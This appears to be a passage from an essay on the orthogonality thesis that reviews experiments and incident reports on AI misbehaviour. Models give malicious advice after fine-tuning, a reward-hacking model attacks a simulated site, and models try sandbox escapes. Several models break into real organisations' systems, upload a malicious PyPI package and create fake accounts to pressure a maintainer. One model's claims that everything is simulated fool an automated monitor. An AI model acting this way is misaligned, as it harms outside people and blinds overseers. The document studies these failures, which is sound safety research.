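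Living things can choose what to do because natural selection has given them preferences that rule out most options in advance. An animal spits out a bitter berry without considering every possible consequence of eating it. Heylighen thinks language models acquire something similar from human writing, absorbing people's values along with their knowledge. In his view, an intelligence without such values could not work out what to pay attention to, so a real paperclip maximiser would be unable to narrow down its options.

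Heylighen is probably right that any capable agent needs a sense of what is relevant. But an agent can know what matters to people without wanting the same things. People have written a great deal about cruelty, fraud and revenge, so a model that learns from their writing learns about bad values as well as good ones. Heylighen says that language models get their goals from their users' prompts and have no drive of their own. A user with bad aims could therefore use everything the model had learned from people with better values.

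A more moderate view is that intelligence influences an agent's goals without determining them, a relationship one defender calls "oblique". Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. He would pay a little for each swap and end up with his original drink and less money. A more intelligent man would notice this and make his preferences consistent. Learning can also change the concepts an agent uses to describe its goals. "Paperclip" is a natural category in an office, but it might seem strange to an agent that thought about the world in terms of fundamental physics.

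These examples make it doubtful that we can always divide a mind into beliefs that improve with learning and goals that stay the same. However, the man could make his preferences consistent by ranking any of the three drinks first. The defender of the oblique view accepts this and does not claim that all intelligent agents would end up with the same goals.

In 2026 another forum writer argued that competition would eliminate agents with pointless goals. Agents devoted to something like paperclips would be unlikely to end up in control, because agents that valued intelligence and kept their options open would do better. Critics replied that the orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, and that hardly anyone thinks competition makes all goals equally likely. One suggested that a single agent might gain control early and then have no rivals. The writer answered that even this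 agent would have to cope with errors, expansion and conflict among its own parts, as empires have had to.

That answer makes it less likely that a pointless goal would last forever, but an agent could do enormous harm before its goal led to its downfall. The winners would not necessarily be good for people either. The writer expects them to pursue greater intelligence, and they might want our resources for that, just as a paperclip maximiser would want them for paperclips.

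### Changing how a model behaves

Experiments on language models show that a small amount of training can change how they behave in many unrelated situations. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user had not asked for and was not told about. The model then gave malicious advice in ordinary conversation and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. When the examples showed a user asking for the flawed code for a security class, the training did not have this effect. The model seems to have learned from the apparent purpose of the code as well as the code itself.

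In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic reported a related result about "reward hacking", or earning a reward through a loophole without doing what the designers intended. Researchers had trained a version of its model Claude Opus 4.8 in settings that encouraged reward hacking. They then gave this version and eight ordinary Claude models a security exercise that could not be completed honestly, only by attacking a simulated copy of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and data. The ordinary models never attacked it, but the reward-hacking version did in 38% of runs.

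This result seems to go against Railton's hypothesis, because the model could still carry out an attack with several stages after training that made it behave worse. But the researchers made each stage easy to measure the model's willingness rather than its skill, so its general problem-solving might still have suffered.

Training can also improve a model's conduct. Anthropic uses exercises in which a legitimate obstacle makes a task impossible, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure and does not try to get round the obstacle. Researchers trained a copy of a half-trained version of another model, Claude Mythos 5, with more of these exercises. They tested how far the half-trained version, the copy and the finished Mythos 5 twisted evidence or rules to justify carrying on with a task. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, the half-trained version averaged about 5.2, the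 finished Mythos 5 about 4.1 and the copy about 2.8.

Anthropic had left early versions of these exercises out of Mythos 5's training, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. The company now thinks that leaving them out was a mistake and that they were not particularly responsible for the laziness. If that is right, developers can change how a model handles obstacles without making it much less useful. Making the model more capable did not produce this change on its own.

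Differences between finished models are also hard to explain by capability alone. In one of Anthropic's tests, the only solution to a simulated security exercise lay outside the permitted area. Researchers counted how often each model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. In another test, a model could complete ordinary technical work only by probing or breaking out of its "sandbox", the restricted environment meant to contain it. The models are listed roughly from older to newer:

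| Claude model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1, the most capable of these models, never tried to leave its sandbox, but it did something severely harmful in a third of the security exercises. Another AI system ran the tests and tried to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce. Even so, the models' behaviour does not steadily improve or worsen as they become more capable.

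More capable AI models tend to agree better with human moral judgements. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, attribute this largely to developers' safety training, and add that capable models without such training do not show the same agreement. This fits Bostrom's thesis that intelligence can accompany good conduct but does not guarantee it.

### Why conduct is weak evidence about final goals

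None of these experiments directly measures a model's final goals. A model that attacks a simulated company might be aiming to finish its task, earn a reward or please its testers, and it could behave the same way in each case. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis predicts that agents with very different final goals will often behave alike, which would make those goals even harder to infer from behaviour.

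It can also be impossible to tell from a choice whether an agent has unusual beliefs or unusual goals. Suppose that Ann and Ben can each have a ticket for soup, valid only if it rains tomorrow, or a ticket for ice cream, valid only if it is sunny. They value the tickets as follows:

- Ann thinks rain and sun are equally likely. She values soup at 6 and ice cream at 4, so the soup ticket is worth 0.5 × 6 = 3 and the ice cream ticket 0.5 × 4 = 2.
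- Ben thinks there is a 75% chance of rain. He values soup at 4 and ice cream at 8, so the soup ticket is worth 0.75 × 4 = 3 and the ice cream ticket 0.25 × 8 = 2.

Both choose soup, although Ben likes ice cream twice as much. The defender of the oblique view points out that we can always change an agent's probabilities and adjust its values to keep its choices the same.

An AI model that breaks into a real company's computers may think the company is fictional, or it may know the company is real and not care. Telling the model that the company is real can help show which explanation is right, because the model should stop if it lacked only that information.

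### Models that mistook the internet for a simulation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Anthropic later found a fourth incident and investigated why the models had acted as they did.

In each test, a model had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional organisation's computers. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. The instructions did not say which systems were off limits.

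The models therefore began with false information through no fault of their own, like the man whose gin bottle contains petrol. Anthropic at first explained the incidents similarly, saying that they were closer to operational failures and that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the simulation. Anthropic later decided it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

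In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details that one of them leaked to get into a real security company's database. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly wrote that all this was a simulation.

Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that this was false. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of information it had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of these pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident itself, the model had clearly recognised such evidence only three times, or in about 1% of its actions. So it could interpret the evidence correctly, but usually failed to do so while working on the task.

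Some initial doubt that the internet was real would have been reasonable. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, which may make models too ready to assume that they are in one. Suppose a model is 99% sure that it is in a simulation, then sees something ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. It should then think there is about a 9% chance that the internet is real. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength should raise that to about 50%, and a third to about 91%.

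A model could resist this conclusion by supposing that the simulation was extremely realistic, since a perfect copy of the internet would look just like the real one. Mythos 5 did something like this when security companies' automatic scanners installed its package, treating the scanners as scripted characters in the exercise. AIXI's belief in a hostile environment can survive for a similar reason.

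A model that cannot rule out that its targets are real should consider what will happen if they are. Suppose that finishing the exercise is worth 1 and harming a real company is worth −100. If there is a 5% chance that the company is real, attacking has an expected value of 1 − (0.05 × 100) = −4, while stopping is worth 0. In one follow-up test, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When researchers asked why it was going ahead, it lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less and kept going. More generally, when it admitted some possibility of harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it fell back in 56% of cases on saying that everything was simulated. It stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%.

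Researchers also replayed parts of the incident, adding signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to uploading the package. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of them, about as often as before.

Explicit statements did affect the model's behavior, however. When researchers added a line saying that the server was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task made it stop 90% of the time when placed immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came in between.

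I think missing information explains how Mythos 5 got into this situation, but not why it carried on for so long. It had enough evidence to correct its mistake, and its copies could interpret that evidence. It reasoned badly, repeatedly reaching conclusions that allowed it to continue. It also showed too little concern about a risk it sometimes admitted. These two faults are hard to separate, because a model that cares too much about finishing its task may judge evidence by whether it interferes with the task.

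Anthropic also checked whether the model's internal activity contradicted its claims that its surroundings were simulated, using a tool that describes this activity in writing. In 19% of the actions in which Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the descriptions indicated that the surroundings were real. But such tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats this as weak evidence. Replays also have limits, because they start from a transcript in which the model may already have behaved badly, which could make it more likely to continue.

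The other models fell short in different ways. Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It realised the company was real but assumed it had agreed to take part. In replays, adding a record that showed a business several years old barely changed how often the model interacted with the company's system (67% of the time, compared with 69% before). Adding a notice that access was forbidden reduced this to 23%, and a firmer note from the user reduced it to zero.

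Opus 4.7 was therefore wrong mainly about whether it had permission. This was partly because nobody had told it which systems were off limits, but it also hardly ever considered the question, although it could have asked. It raised ownership or permission in only 1.5% of replays. When researchers asked who had given it permission to attack a real company, it always acknowledged that nobody had.

A third model, which Anthropic used only for research, did try to find out where it was. After its target went offline, it ran a long series of tests and wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the internet. It judged 31% of the evidence from this period to be a sign of a real system, while a separate copy of the model judged 66% to be. It later recognised the name of a real company and stopped attacking it. But when researchers replayed the incident from that point, the model stopped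 within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays.

This model was more concerned about real people than its actions suggest. When researchers gave it a way to end the task without penalty if the test had broken down, it always used it within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. An early version of Opus 4.6, the model in the fourth incident, tried to quit when it could no longer reach its target, but the command did not work. It tried seven more times during the run and, between attempts, broke into an outsider's computer. Both models might have done no harm if they had been able to quit.

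### A case without the false briefing

Mythos 5 also behaved badly in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise's intended limits in ways that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. The institute reported no real-world harm.

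Researchers at the institute then put models in simulated versions of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The problem was especially marked in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

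This is stronger evidence of missing concern than the earlier incidents, because the model could give the right answer about harm and still attack. It could also be a failure to apply what it knew, since a model that gives the right answer when asked may not produce that answer while working on a task. The difference hardly matters to the people it targets, but to tell which explanation is right, we would need to know whether the model still attacked with its own answer in its context.

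Bad reasoning of this kind can also mislead whoever is supervising a model. When Anthropic tested an automatic monitor on the record of the PyPI incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning claimed that everything was simulated. When researchers removed that reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about 50%.

These incidents do not show that any of the models had a harmful final goal. Anthropic found no sign that they were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks, working with other AI systems or trying to evade oversight. But even without a strange final goal, an agent can cause the kind of harm that worries Bostrom, on a small scale, by giving an ordinary task too much weight relative to everything else. Heylighen's point that language models have no drive of their own is therefore less reassuring, since a user's prompt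 was enough to start these attacks.

### What people expect of intelligent machines

Most people have never heard of the orthogonality thesis, but they may already have an opinion about its claim. Myers and Everett tested this in nine preregistered experiments with 3,895 participants. In one, 695 people in the UK read a short description of a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI, and learned that experts had rated the agent's intelligence either extremely high or very low. Participants judged both the man and the AI to be more moral when the rating was high.

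People might mean only that an intelligent machine would know more about morality, which defenders of the orthogonality thesis can accept. Myers and Everett therefore ran further experiments that defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. They asked separately about two things:

- Moral competence: whether the agent understands moral rules, can predict which actions will have good or bad results, and can explain why an action is right or wrong.
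- Moral motivation: whether the agent wants to avoid harm, help others and be fair.

In one of these experiments, 362 people first rated an agent of very low intelligence, then read that a breakthrough had made it superhumanly intelligent and rated it again. They expected it to become much more morally competent and also more motivated to act morally. The increase in expected motivation was larger for the AI (about 1.07 standard deviations) than for the human (0.56). Participants therefore inferred moral motivation from greater intelligence, an inference that is unreliable if the orthogonality thesis is true.

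The participants may have been showing the halo effect, the tendency to assume that someone with one good trait has others, rather than applying a theory about how intelligence leads to goodness. The same experiments provide some evidence of this, because participants who read that an agent was more moral also rated it as more intelligent. But in a final experiment, 365 people were asked directly how a rise in intelligence would change an agent, and they still expected both its moral competence and its moral motivation to increase.

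In the final experiment, participants expected a more intelligent AI to be both more trustworthy and more dangerous. Those who expected a larger increase in moral motivation tended to expect more trustworthiness and less danger. When Myers and Everett accounted for these expectations about motivation, participants who expected greater moral competence did not tend to expect less danger.

The experiments don't show whether participants were right about any actual machine, and people in other countries might answer differently. Someone who has used several AI systems might have noticed that the more capable ones usually behave better. Myers and Everett reply that this would be a poor reason to trust a system without the same safety training. They add that such training makes a system act as people prefer, which is not the same as making it care about them.
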